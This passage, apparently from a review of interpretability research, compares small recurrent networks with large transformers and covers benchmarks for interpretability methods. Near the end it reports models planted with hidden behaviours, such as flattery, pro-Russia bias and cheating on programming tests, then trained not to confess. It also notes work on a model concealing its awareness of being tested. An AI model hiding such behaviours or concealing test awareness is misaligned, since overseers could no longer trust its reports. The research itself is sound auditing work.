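   where D is a matrix that keeps the count coordinates and sets the rest to zero.
3. Let the network continue from h_new, and compare its output with what the algorithm would do after the same swap. If the source has seen five tokens and the target two, the network should now produce five responses.
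4. Use gradient descent to adjust Q, but not the network, until the outputs match as well as possible. Then test the rotation on new pairs.

For example, suppose the sum of a network's two units encodes the count and their difference encodes the phase. The target state is (3, 1) and the source state is (4, 6). Replacing the target's count with the source's should give (6, 4), which has the source's sum, 10, and the target's difference, 2. Swapping only one unit gives (4, 1) or (3, 6), and neither has the right sum and difference. DAS can find the right swap because its rotation can mix the units.

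Grant and colleagues found that some networks matched the proposed algorithm very closely, while others matched it only approximately or not at all. Seemingly minor changes to the task could greatly affect how close the match was. A match is stronger evidence than a successful probe because the researchers predicted how the network would behave after a specific intervention and then observed that behavior.

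### When a successful swap misleads

A swap can succeed by putting the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose three units have activity (x, y, z), and the output is z + 2y. Both x and z always equal a variable that is either +1 or −1, and y is always 0. The output therefore equals z, and x has no effect on it.

The direction (1, 1, 0) mixes x and y. Swapping the activity along it from a source where the variable is +1 into a target where it is −1 changes the target's state from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1) and the output from −1 to +1. The swap works only because it gives y a value that y never has in normal operation, yet the output changes exactly as it would if the direction held the variable and the network used it.

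DAS could select this direction because it searches for a swap that produces the right output. A researcher can guard against this by checking whether the altered states resemble ordinary ones and by swapping each part of the direction separately. In the example, swapping x alone changes nothing, and neither does swapping y alone, since y is 0 in both states.

Another problem is that the mapping can be too flexible. A rotation of 4,096 units already has about 8.4 million adjustable values, and Grant and colleagues also allowed other invertible linear transformations because rotations sometimes failed. If researchers allowed any nonlinear function, they could match almost any successful network to almost any algorithm that gives the right answers. After each swap, the function could look up an ordinary state that leads to the required output and put the network into it, so the match wouldn't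 show that the network itself uses the algorithm.

To detect this, researchers can test the mapping on values of the variable that they left out when fitting it. They can also fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network. If it fits the untrained network equally well, the match isn't evidence of what the trained network has learned.

A swap along one direction can also fail to change the answer even when the network uses the variable. The network may keep copies of the variable in several places, so changing only one has no effect.

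### What researchers can change in brains and networks

How far researchers can test whether a system uses a variable depends on their access to it:

| | Brain | Small recurrent network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity they can read | A small sample of neurons | Every unit | Every unit, with access to the model |
| Exact repeat of a trial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to activity | Limited, often to whole groups of neurons | Any unit or direction | Any unit or direction, with access to the model |
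| Repeating the training | A few animals | Thousands of networks | Usually too expensive |

Pagan and colleagues could silence a region of a rat's frontal cortex with light, but could not replace only the evidence about pitch stored there with evidence from another trial. That kind of swap takes a few lines of code in a small network. Neuroscientists often have to rely on decoding because they lack precise interventions, but that reason doesn't apply to researchers with access to a language model's activity.

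Deciding what to change is much harder in a large model. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 4,096 values for each token, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about 147 million values in the residual stream alone. A recurrent network with 256 units produces 256,000 values over 1,000 steps. Researchers also usually know which variables the small network's task requires, whereas a language model may use variables that nobody has thought to look for.

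Most published lie-detection tests used open-weight models, because only the developer can read or change the internal activity of a private model. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, describes attempts to measure whether the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so, and experiments that inhibited its internal representations of that awareness.

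## From small recurrent networks to large transformers

A mechanism found in a small recurrent network is weak evidence about a large transformer if the transformer can perform the task another way. Differences in architecture, size or training could each make that possible. Researchers have tested whether these differences change the mechanism by training several architectures on one task, or one architecture at several sizes or on different data.

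### Counting with and without a running total

Grant and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of architectures. They trained networks to read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of responses. The networks included two kinds of gated recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, and transformers with one or two layers. The researchers analysed them only after accuracy had passed 99 percent.

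A recurrent network that reads a series of tokens and must then produce the same number of responses has to keep some form of running count. It carries forward only its hidden state, so that state has to differ after four tokens and after five. When the response token differed from the counted tokens, distributed alignment search found a count that rose by one with each counted token and fell by one with each response.

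A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it can work out the answer afresh at each step. Suppose each token to be counted has the value +1, each response has the value −1, and attention weights them all equally. After D tokens and R responses, their average is

(D − R) / (D + R)

which is zero exactly when the network should stop. With five tokens and two responses it is 3/7, and after the fifth response it is 0. No position has to store a count.

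To test whether the two-layer transformers stored a count, Grant and colleagues replaced all the activity at the latest position after the first layer with activity from a different sequence. In a recurrent network, this swap would replace the count, but it left the transformers' behavior unchanged in 96.4 percent of trials. In one-layer transformers that received no information about position, adding one more token's contribution to the attention sum moved the stopping point as predicted every time. Transformers that did receive position information partly relied on it until the researchers inserted filler tokens so that position no longer indicated the count.

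Grant and colleagues also proved that a shallow transformer cannot keep updating a total step by step. Information moves between positions only through attention, so if each total has to be computed from the one before it, each layer can make only one update. A two-layer transformer therefore gets no further than two steps, and by the same argument a 36-layer model would get no further than 36. The limit applies only to totals built up one at a time. Attention can also add up all the tokens at once, because addition gives the same result in any order.

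These results show that recurrent networks need a running count for this task whether or not the transformer uses one. The probability of finding a count in a small recurrent network is therefore 1 even if the transformer has none, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1. Finding a running count in any number of recurrent networks provides no evidence that a transformer keeps one.

### Models that write out their reasoning

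Grant and colleagues point out that a transformer can track a running total if it writes down intermediate results, because it then reads its own output as new input. This exception matters because many current language models reason in writing before they answer.

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to count up to 20 short records scattered through long passages. The models either answered at once or reasoned in writing first. When they answered at once, their median accuracy in 1,000-token passages fell from 100 percent for 3 records to 30 percent for 10 and zero for 20. Across counts of 1 to 20 and passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

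The team then examined two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. When the models answered immediately, certain heads spread their attention over most of the records together. Disabling those heads changed Qwen's answer by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count and Gemma's by 24.7 percent, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed the answers by 4.0 and 6.0 percent. This mechanism closely resembles the solution that Grant and colleagues found in small transformers.

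When the models reasoned in writing, attention heads attended to one record at a time as the model listed it. Interventions suggested that the models also updated an internal counter with each item, even when they did not number the list. In Qwen, activity at a listed item identified the item's place in the list 98 percent of the time. When the model answered immediately, activity at a record in the passage identified its place only 46 percent of the time.

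A probe alone could have been misleading here. Even when the models answered immediately, linear regression on their activity could estimate how many records had appeared so far, explaining 91 percent of the variance in Qwen and 83 percent in Gemma. But shifting the activity along the direction the regression found did not reliably raise or lower the answer.

So the same language model can count in two ways, and a recurrent network is a better guide to the method that uses written reasoning. The resemblance is partial because the model, unlike a recurrent network, can look back at the passage and at its own list. The model can also miss a record. If each retrieval fails independently with probability γ, the chance of counting N records correctly is about (1 − γ)^N. With a failure rate of 2 percent and 20 records, that is about 67 percent.

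### Using the same weights at every step

Besides attention, recurrent networks and transformers differ in how they share weights. A recurrent network unrolled over time is a layered network in which every layer has the same weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position but usually has different weights in each layer.

In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) worked out how sharing weights over time affects very wide networks, then checked the theory in simulations. They first considered tasks with an input only at the first step and a target only at the last. When the learning signal was weak compared with the randomness in the weights, recurrent and layered networks learned the same representations. Above a critical signal strength, activity became aligned from one step to the next in the recurrent network but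 not in the layered one.

Sharing weights also affected what the networks did at time steps that had no training target. The recurrent network interpolated between the steps it had learned, whereas the layered network tended to fall back towards the average.

A pattern of activity that persists over time in a small recurrent network may therefore come from its shared weights. The analysis of the critical strength used linear networks, and none of the networks had attention, so these results do not predict what a transformer would learn. They do give researchers another modelling choice to rule out before attributing such a pattern to the task.

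### Storing a sequence in too few units

Networks with the same architecture can solve the same task differently depending on their size. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs with between 48 and 1,024 units to read up to nine symbols, each from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. The smallest network repeated 95 percent of the sequences without error, and the largest repeated all of them.

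The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, so that swapping the activity in that subspace would change only the symbol at that position. This failed in the smaller networks, so they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. When that also failed in the smallest networks, they examined the gates. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, letting in less of each new symbol. This suggested that the network stored every symbol in the same space and used magnitude to mark each symbol's position.

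Decimal numbers can store a sequence in a similar way. For example, 3.72 stores the digits 3, 7 and 2. The leading digit is easy to read, and subtracting it leaves 0.72, which reveals the next one. Subtracting 0.3, the difference between 7 and 4 scaled for that position, changes the second digit from 7 to 4. But multiplying by a fixed constant can't extract the second digit from every such number, because the result also depends on the other digits. Csordás and colleagues call the network's version an onion representation, since the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

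They tested this idea by adding the difference between two symbols to the hidden state, scaled according to position. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence:

| Units | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaled for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
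| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A likely reason is lack of space. Separate subspaces would require the network to distinguish nearly 300 combinations of symbol and position, which is a lot for 64 units. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, one for each symbol.

A researcher who tested linear interventions only on 64-unit networks would have rejected a method that works perfectly on 1,024-unit networks. Failures usually carry over from small networks to large ones more easily than successes do, but this one did not. Probes on the 64-unit networks would also have been misleading, because neither linear nor nonlinear probes could read the whole sequence at once, while a probe that removed each symbol before decoding the next was almost perfect.

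Whether a network's representations are linear seems to depend on how many units it has relative to what it has to store, so even large networks may not always be linear. Csordás and colleagues note that language models also pack an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream. However, onion representations suit only sequences that a network recalls in a fixed order. They also depended on feeding each output back in as the next input. Equally small networks trained without this feedback stored positions in separate linear subspaces.

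Later work has found more exceptions to linear coding, including some in transformers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that networks represent all features as linear directions from the weaker claim that they represent some this way. Many studies support the weaker claim. The survey's counterexamples to the stronger claim include the circular codes that transformers use for days of the week and the onion representation. Its example of the onion representation still comes from the 2024 GRUs.

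Researchers cannot solve the problem just by using more flexible interventions. The position-scaled intervention worked on the largest GRUs even though they had a separate subspace for each position, so its success does not show which code a network uses. In one version of the counting task, Grant and colleagues found that a general linear map matched a GRU to two different algorithms with over 95 percent accuracy. A flexible enough map may also learn to perform the task itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that a nonlinear map fitted the proposed algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, while the success of a linear map followed the network's own performance more closely.

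### Numbers on a circle

The way some networks encode numbers for addition looks like one of the best examples of a finding that carried over from small networks to large ones. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers found in 2023 that small transformers trained on modular addition place numbers on a circle and add them by rotation. Modular addition keeps only the remainder, as a clock does with hours.

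To add last digits this way, give each digit n the angle 36n degrees and represent it by the cosine and sine of that angle. The digit 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is the same direction as 72 degrees, or the digit 2. This is correct, since 7 + 5 = 12. The network can calculate the new position from the old ones with the usual trigonometric identities, such as

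cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

These networks were transformers, although some of Murray's recurrent networks also used rotation to add numbers and find the remainder. Other researchers then looked for the code in language models. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that the models' number embeddings (the vectors that first represent each number) contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark described circuits that use such patterns for addition.

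Fu and colleagues found the same repeating patterns in transformers, recurrent language models and simple word embeddings, and in a plain list of how often each number appears in the training text. That list presumably has the pattern because people write round numbers more often than others. A repeating pattern alone is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything about arithmetic.

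A more demanding test is whether a linear probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding. A repeating pattern means that numbers with different last digits have different embeddings on average, but the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit can vary so much that the groups overlap. The researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and scored the probes from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect accuracy. The transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent architecture, scored 78. An LSTM scored near zero, although its repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

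The LSTM, the closest of these networks to the ones neuroscientists use, did not learn a usable code for last digits from predicting text. Gated DeltaNet, which is also recurrent, did learn one, so recurrence was not the obstacle. The LSTM learned the code once it had residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. A researcher who studied only the original LSTM could have wrongly concluded that predicting text does not produce such a code. Size made little difference among pretrained language models, since probes for the last digit were nearly perfect in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

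Fu and colleagues also compared training on varied text with training on addition alone. To find out what the networks learn from text, they altered the training data in various ways:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 29 |
| Each number replaced by one drawn at random according to its overall frequency | About 0 |

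So the transformer learned the code from the words and other numbers that appear near each number, without having to practise sums. The code does seem to help with sums, though. In later training on addition, the model that had learned from the original text improved markedly faster than the one that had learned from randomly drawn numbers.

Transformers trained only on addition learned the last-digit code when the numbers had up to nine digits, but not when each number and the total fitted in a single token. Each token held up to three digits. In the longer sums, the network has to calculate each group of three digits as a remainder after dividing by 1,000. For example, 700 + 600 gives 300 and carries 1 into the next group. These networks learned the code with either of two training algorithms. The single-token sums needed no remainder. There, the networks' representations depended on the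 algorithm and the random starting weights, and probes for the last digit stayed near chance.

The codes that networks learned also depended on the number base. Networks trained on sums in base 10 developed codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 developed codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. Both bases are products of different primes, which lets a network split the problem into smaller independent ones. Base 16 does not allow this, and networks trained in that base learned no such codes.

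This history gives only qualified support to inferences from small networks. The small networks supplied a good hypothesis, since researchers looked for the code in language models and found it. But they did not explain why language models have the code, because addition does not by itself require it and language models can acquire it for another reason.

### Language models with recurrent layers

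Some recurrent networks are themselves large language models, which makes it possible to change the architecture while keeping the size and training similar. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three methods developed for transformers to two such families, Mamba and RWKV:

- Steering adds a vector to the model's activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. The vector is the average difference in activity between examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not.
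- A lens reads a prediction of the next token from a layer in the middle of the network.
- Probes look for the correct answer in models trained to give wrong ones.

All three methods worked to some extent. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. In both models, it had little or no effect on several behaviours, including flattering the user. Lenses worked much as they do in transformers, with predictions improving from layer to layer.

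For the probe test, the researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned Bob and correctly when it mentioned Alice. They fitted probes on easy questions mentioning Alice and tested them on hard questions mentioning Bob. Averaged over 11 tasks, a standard linear probe ranked true answers above false ones 76 percent of the time in Mamba and 69 percent in the transformer. In both models, the probe was close to chance on two of the arithmetic tasks.

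This is good evidence that some methods do not depend on attention. The lens works without it because it relies on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV have as well as transformers. A typical recurrent network in neuroscience has no residual stream running through a deep stack of layers, so the result does not show that methods carry over from those networks to language models. Paulo and colleagues also did not try to work out the steps of a computation in detail, as researchers can do in small networks by analyzing fixed points.

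Fixed points may not carry over even to other recurrent networks. To allow fast training, models such as Mamba use an update that is linear in the old state:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + b_t

Here A_t and b_t can depend on the current input but not on the old state. Under constant input, such a layer has one fixed point, none, or a continuous range of them. It therefore cannot have the eight separate stable points that standard-trained networks with a nonlinear update use to solve the 3-bit memory task. It could still remember the bits by keeping its state almost unchanged until a pulse arrives. But every nearby state would then persist equally well, so the state would not return to its earlier value after a disturbance.

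Some current language models, such as Kimi Linear, combine recurrent layers with attention layers. Fu and colleagues found the repeating number patterns in Kimi Linear's embeddings. Paulo and colleagues excluded such hybrids from their study because they wanted to test purely recurrent models. The argument that a recurrent network must keep a running count does not apply to hybrids, because their attention layers can still access earlier tokens. Researchers would need to find out which layers a hybrid uses for a given task before choosing the better comparison.

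### Tracking the length of a line

A study of one of Anthropic's models gives a more direct comparison with neuroscience. A model that predicts the next token in fixed-width text has to predict line breaks. To do this well, it has to track how many characters are already on the line and determine whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it has to compute the character count.

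*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model represents the number of characters as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional part of its activity. Families of features, which are patterns that each become active on relatively few tokens, divide the curve into sections. The paper compares these features to place cells, because each responds to a certain range of counts, much as a place cell responds to a certain part of a room. The model adds up the lengths of tokens to find the position on the curve, and attention heads then twist the curve to help estimate how much space is left.

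Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 researchers had already found individual neurons that tracked line length in recurrent networks trained on text. Someone who then predicted that a large transformer ten years later would also track line length would have been right, but wrong to expect it to use a single neuron. The transformer represents line length with a curve and families of features.

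The resemblance to place cells is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it might seem. Dorrell and Whittington calculated that place cells are the best code under several objectives when neurons are plentiful, so many systems that have to represent a position or a count could develop such units without sharing any other part of their computation.

Not all language models match Claude, so even an inference from one large language model to another needs checking. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reported differences from the original result. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

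### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. If capable networks do converge in this way, differences in architecture and training would matter much less.

The hypothesis has only partly survived correction for chance. In tests by Gröger and colleagues, the trend remained for shared nearest neighbours but weakened greatly for global scores, including CKA and the Procrustes distance. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between those neighbours. The team found the same pattern between language models and models trained on video, although the smaller video models showed little agreement with language models of any size.

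*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that this comparison mixes two distinctions, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the global scores depend on distances or similar quantities. It therefore introduces a global score that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the items into a tree with the smallest total length. A tree of n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. Some links join distant clusters, so the tree reflects how the whole collection is arranged.

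After correction for chance, agreement about these links also tended to increase with capability. The researchers then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the models agree about its length:

w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

where d_X and d_Y are the lengths in the two models after rescaling. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 1 percent, the weight is 0.99 when τ is 1, but 0.37 when τ is 0.01 and practically zero when τ is 0.0001. As the researchers made the test stricter, agreement fell and the trend with capability flattened, for neighbours as well as for the tree. Some decline is inevitable under such strict settings. Still, both studies suggest that models converge more on which items belong together than on the exact geometry.

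This gives limited support to inferences from small recurrent networks. The studies compared large models trained on broad collections of images, video or text, and none included a small network trained on a single task. The hypothesis also predicts that agreement grows with capability, so it gives little reason to expect agreement from the least capable networks. Finally, agreement about which pictures and captions are alike does not test claims about particular shapes and dynamics, such as line attractors or rings of fixed points.

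### Features of a task that predict the outcome

One question the experiments suggest asking before applying a finding from a small network to a large model is whether the task's answer depends on the order in which the network combines its inputs. If it doesn't, attention can combine them all at once. The dots task mostly requires adding up noisy evidence, so a transformer could average the relevant signal over time without a line attractor. Path integration is also a sum when each movement has a known direction and length. On the 3-bit task, a transformer could look back to the most recent pulse on each channel.

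Tasks in which order matters, such as following a ball under one of several cups as someone swaps them, can be solved in fewer ways. Counting the swaps is not enough to locate the ball. But a transformer could still, in principle, combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and cover 1,024 swaps in 10 rounds. A recurrent network that updates the ball's position after every swap would not use these intermediate results. A language model that reasons in writing, however, can also go through the swaps one by one.

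A network's representation may also depend on how much it has to store relative to its size and whether it can recall items in a fixed order. Small GRUs used onion representations when space was short and they could recover the symbols one after another. Larger GRUs, and small ones that did not receive their own outputs as input, used separate subspaces. A match between a small network and a large one is more plausible if both have similar spare capacity and the same access to their earlier outputs.

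The details of the training data matter more than the name of the task. Training on addition produced a code for last digits when sums ran over several tokens, but not when they fitted in one token. Researchers should ask whether the training examples force the network to solve the subproblem that the proposed mechanism would solve. For a language model, they should also ask whether ordinary text already contains the pattern, since a model can learn it from text without performing the task.

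Findings about which variables are present in a network generally carried over from small recurrent networks to large transformers better than findings about how the network computes them. Both kinds of network had access to the count, the last digit or the length of a line, but they often stored or computed it differently. Researchers worked out most explanations for these differences after seeing the results, usually from a single task. A stronger test would use the features of a new task to predict whether a small recurrent network and a large transformer will share a mechanism, before examining either.

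## Testing interpretability methods on networks that are already understood

Researchers can use a small network to test the methods they intend to use on a large model, even if the two models share no mechanisms.

### Why study a substitute

Neuroscientists use trained networks as stand-ins for brains because they can record only a small part of a brain. An AI developer can read every activation and weight of its own model, so it is not obvious why anyone should study a substitute for it.

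Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the advantages of this access in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can make unlimited recordings, intervene easily, and all study exactly the same model, whereas no two animals have the same neurons. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a participant's account of the Cosyne conference, Olah told neuroscientists there that language models are easier to study than brains.

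This is a convincing objection to transferring findings but a weaker one to testing methods, because full access gives researchers data without a way to check their interpretation of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends evaluating interpretations on models whose true explanation researchers already know.

Small networks also take so little compute to train that researchers can train thousands of them and measure how often a method fails. If a method gives the right answer on all of n networks, its error rate on similar networks is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is 10 percent for 30 networks and 0.1 percent for 3,000.

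Finally, outsiders can study small networks even though they lack a developer's access to closed models. This is the weakest of the replies, because outsiders can also study large models with public weights.

None of these replies is a reason to use recurrent networks in particular. A small transformer with a known mechanism would also work, and it is more like the large model. Researchers also usually work out a trained recurrent network's mechanism with the same kinds of methods they want to test, so they need some independent knowledge of the mechanism to check the results against. Mante and colleagues got theirs from the network's weights when they checked their regression method.

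### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested common neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers. They treated the first ten seconds of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

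A good explanation of the chip would describe how it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and small data stores called registers. None of the methods led to such an explanation:

| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Force each transistor in turn to stay on | 186 transistors each stopped just one game from starting | Transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
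| Relate activity to screen brightness | Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one area's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | Missed the reverse influence in Pitfall |
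| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Says little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording knew the state of every transistor and wire, so a lack of data did not cause their difficulty. Their study therefore also responds to the objection about full access.

However, engineers designed the chip, whereas training produces a neural network. The researchers also could not isolate one computation at a time. They suggest that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, and that they could have searched for adding circuits if they had known to expect them. AI researchers can often control a model's inputs precisely enough to isolate one operation and test a specific hypothesis about it. The study is therefore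 stronger evidence against cruder practices, such as disabling a component and naming it after whatever behaviour disappears.

### Identifying the right architecture

Researchers can test similarity scores by replacing the brain with a network they know. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) did this in *System Identification of Neural Systems* with six image-recognition architectures: three convolutional networks, a recurrent one, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer. They used each as the target in turn and tested whether the candidate with the same architecture scored highest. In all but one case, the target and the matching candidate had different random starting weights.

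Linear regression identified the right architecture for most layers. But at some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent network scored highest. A neuroscientist with the same result might have concluded that the target was recurrent. CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, although some other architectures scored nearly as high.

Real studies are harder because no candidate network has exactly the same architecture as the brain. Han and colleagues removed the matching architecture and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, to see whether the scores could at least identify the right family. Across three targets, CKA showed no significant difference between the families at 15 layers, and regression showed none at 10. A researcher who tested only a few networks from each family could easily have chosen the wrong family. The same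 test is the relevant one for comparing a small recurrent network with a large transformer, whose architectures never match exactly.

Realistic images distinguished the architectures better than textures and noise did. AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Regression scores against the brain may therefore already be too close to their ceiling to show much advantage of one architecture over another.

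These tests involved no measurement noise. When Avitan and Golan added realistic variability to a similar test with behavioural data, the test made systematic mistakes, tending to select certain models even when another model had generated the data.

### Networks that imitate a known random process

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between states an observer can't see, each with its own probabilities of producing different visible outputs. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as the outputs of such models. The networks received only random noise as input and produced one of three symbols at each step. The researchers chose the hidden states and the probabilities of moving between them, so they knew what process the networks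 had to imitate, but not how the networks would do it.

Without noise, the networks settled at a single fixed point, whereas networks trained on the 3-bit memory task have a stable fixed point for each state they must remember. With noise, their activity moved around closed loops, slowly in some regions and quickly between them. Networks trained on longer chains of hidden states did not develop more of these slow regions, so counting the regions would have given a researcher the wrong number of hidden states.

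Linearising around the fixed point explained little, because the noise kept pushing the activity away from it. Torre and colleagues instead started many short runs from each location and measured how long the most likely output took to change. The change took more than eight steps on average in the slow regions and between two and eight in the neighbouring "kick zones", where a small push from the noise could trigger a transition.

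In a network trained on two hidden states, two groups of three units started the transitions between regions of activity, and two larger groups accumulated the noise that drove them. When the researchers silenced the small groups or cut off the noise to the larger ones, the activity stayed in one region. Doubling either made it overshoot the next region, while changing other units left the transitions intact.

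These interventions are good evidence for the proposed mechanism, but the researchers had no known mechanism to compare it with. They knew the hidden Markov model, which specified what the network had to produce but not which units should produce it. The study is more useful as a warning about methods. Fixed-point analysis explained the networks trained on the memory task but explained much less about another small recurrent network whose input kept changing.

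### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can know a network's mechanism in advance by building it themselves. Tracr converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. These weights look unlike those of a trained network, so the InterpBench benchmark uses the converted models as templates for training more realistic ones. During training, researchers replace some of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another, and penalise the network if its output differs from what the original program would give after the corresponding swap. They also penalise any influence from components outside the planned circuit, the set of components and connections that should perform the task.

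Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these networks to test AI agents. They told each agent where the circuit was and asked it to work out by experiment what the circuit did. The highest score for sorting the 163 components into five roles was 79 percent, compared with 44 percent for always guessing the most common role. The highest score for describing the tasks correctly was 83 percent. The agents were worse at describing exactly what a component did, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly.

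Planted mechanisms can also reveal problems with the scores researchers use to choose between explanations. A common one, faithfulness, measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when researchers replace all the signals from outside the circuit. One version is

F = −average of D(p_model ‖ p_circuit)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model and the circuit give every possible output the same probability and grows as they differ. A higher F is supposed to mean a better circuit.

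In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and counted how often the one with higher faithfulness was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, this happened in 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the InterpBench task. When they used zeros instead, the figure rose to about 70 percent on two tasks. On one of these, the wrong circuit also scored higher in 71.7 percent of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. Those circuits reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers than the circuits they outscored.

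A made-up example shows how replacing signals can mislead. Suppose a unit outputs u + v − 3 when this is positive and zero otherwise, and v is always 3. The unit then passes on any positive value of u. If a researcher leaves v out of the circuit and replaces it with zero, the unit outputs zero unless u is greater than 3, so the circuit would look wrong even though it correctly identifies u as the important signal.

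When Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected errors disappeared, which supports this kind of explanation. Their standard for the better circuit also relied on replacing signals with activity from other prompts, so it does not perfectly measure whether a circuit is the real mechanism. But the planted circuits reproduced at least 97 percent of the models' answers by that standard, so errors as large as 61 points are hard to dismiss.

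Similar tests exist for recurrent networks. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (Duran Urriago, 2025) compares networks trained on a decision task with models fitted to data. The fitted models could match the data without preserving the trained networks' timescales. A neuroscientist who judged such a model only by its fit could therefore be wrong about how long the system retains evidence.

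### Planted behaviours

Planting an exact mechanism in a large model is much harder than training it to behave in a particular way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

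With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which generated varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent without using the model's internal activity. Tools that did use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. A benchmark that included only the first kind of model would have overstated how useful these tools were.

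A tool can score low even when it finds relevant evidence. On a model that cheated at programming tests, one tool pointed to features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The benchmark measures how well the tool and the agent work together, so a better agent might get more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, making planted behaviours easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training.

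### Why failure usually counts for more

Jonas and Kording asked how anyone could expect a method to work on a brain "unless our methods can deal with a simple processor". The same reasoning applies to large AI models, because a method that works on one should usually work on a simpler system too, although many methods will work only on simple systems.

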